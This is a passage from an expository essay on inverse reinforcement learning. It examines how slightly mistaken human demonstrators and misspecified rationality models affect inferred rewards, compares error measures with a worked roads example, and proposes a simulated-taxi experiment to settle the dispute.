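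This is the best evidence that approximate models can work for real people, but it has several limits. The players were trying to land on the pad, so their internal reward probably matched the environment's. The unknown reward was a single number, so different rewards were unlikely to explain the same behaviour. The models in the series were also blends that moved straight towards the right answer. A researcher improving a model by trial and error has no such series to follow, and Shah and colleagues found that a planner could predict behaviour better while inferring a far worse reward. Hong and colleagues also measured the error in the pad's position, not how well a machine trained on the inferred reward would land.

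### An expert who is slightly mistaken

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with what the machine loses. Its learner sees an expert at work in several environments with different dynamics, infers one reward, and plans for that reward in each environment. An appendix covers an expert who acts on a reward close to the environment's. The machine's loss in any of the environments is then at most a constant times

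(error from limited data) + (the expert's largest loss in any of the environments)

The data error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the expert's loss remains, so the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs. The machine can lose more in an environment that depends on parts of the reward the training environments never revealed.

The proof treats the inferred reward as an accurate estimate of the expert's internal reward, then adds the loss caused by the difference between the internal reward and the environment's. The bound also applies when the expert's β differs from the value the learner assumes. Halving the relative mismatch in β reduces the bound on the expert's loss to a quarter.

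"Slightly mistaken" has a strict meaning here. The part of the deviation that can affect behaviour must have a length of at most

1 / (β·B·H·(H + 1))

where H is the number of steps in the task and B is the largest size of the features. For a single choice with β = 1 and B = 1, the limit is 0.5. The three-option demonstrator qualifies, because removing the average from their deviation leaves a length of 0.41. But the paper's own experiments used β = 20 and 100 steps, for which the limit is about five millionths, while the reward itself could have a length of up to 1. All the experts in those experiments were correct about the objective, so the bound for mistaken experts remains untested. For long tasks it covers only minute mistakes.

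The paper also scores policies by their reward plus a bonus for randomness. The three-option demonstrator loses 0.031 by that measure, which equals the KL divergence. A machine that chooses each option as often as the demonstrator does loses the same amount.

### What each measure counts

Much of the dispute arises because researchers measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward parameters because the designer may not know where the machine will work, and an unfavourable environment can magnify any small disagreement between rewards. Skalse and Abate reject this measure because it can be large when two rewards rank all policies identically and tiny when they rank them in opposite orders.

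The table lists four rewards that a learner might infer when the true values of roads A, B and C are 2.0, 1.8 and 0. The machine always takes the open road with the highest inferred reward. The STARC distances are calculated with all three roads open.

| Inferred rewards of A, B and C | Squared error | STARC distance | Loss with all roads open | Loss with A closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 3.6, 0 | 7.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
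| 1.89, 1.91, 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2.0, 2.3, 0 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2.0, 1.8, 1.9 | 3.61 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.8 |

Doubling every reward does no harm, although it produces the largest squared error. The smallest squared error comes from errors of about 0.1 in each of two rewards, which make the machine take the wrong road. If the learner overvalues C, the machine loses nothing until roadworks close A, and then it loses all the reward it could have earned. The STARC distance partly reflects this risk because it also depends on how the reward ranks B and C.

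A firm that will use the machine on the same roads should care most about the loss with all roads open. If the roads may change, it needs to know the loss in new environments, and good performance in the old ones is weak evidence of that. The error in the parameters is useful mainly when the firm wants the parameter values themselves, for example to set a fare.

For a fixed deviation, the two sides disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. If the Boltzmann model is otherwise correct, a small deviation doesn't cause a large error in the inferred reward. The pessimistic theorems are more worrying when the designer is also wrong about the demonstrator's discounting or beliefs and allows a wide range of possible rewards.

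### An experiment that would decide

An experiment could show how often real people come close to the theorem's worst case, though it couldn't overturn the theorem. The researchers would need to know the environment's reward and the reward each person was pursuing. They could have people drive a simulated taxi and pay them by a stated formula for time, tolls, fuel and scenery. One group would get the taxi firm's real formula, and another would get a formula that overstates the cost of tolls by a known amount. The researchers would then know each person's internal reward to the extent that the payment controls it.

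Several teams would independently build models of the drivers without seeing the formulas, so that the models were wrong in different ways. For each driver and each model, the researchers would infer all four weights and train a machine on them. They would score the machine by the firm's formula on the original roads and on new road networks fixed in advance. They would measure how wrong each model was by how well it predicted trips held back from the learner.

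The optimists would be right about what happens in practice if models that predicted better almost always led to smaller losses, on the new roads as well as the old, whereas finding models that predicted nearly as well as the best but led to much larger losses would prove the pessimists right. In the group with the misleading formula, even the best model should leave a loss about as large as the drivers' own, unless the learner had other evidence about tolls. A much larger loss would mean that errors in the model were adding to the drivers' mistake.
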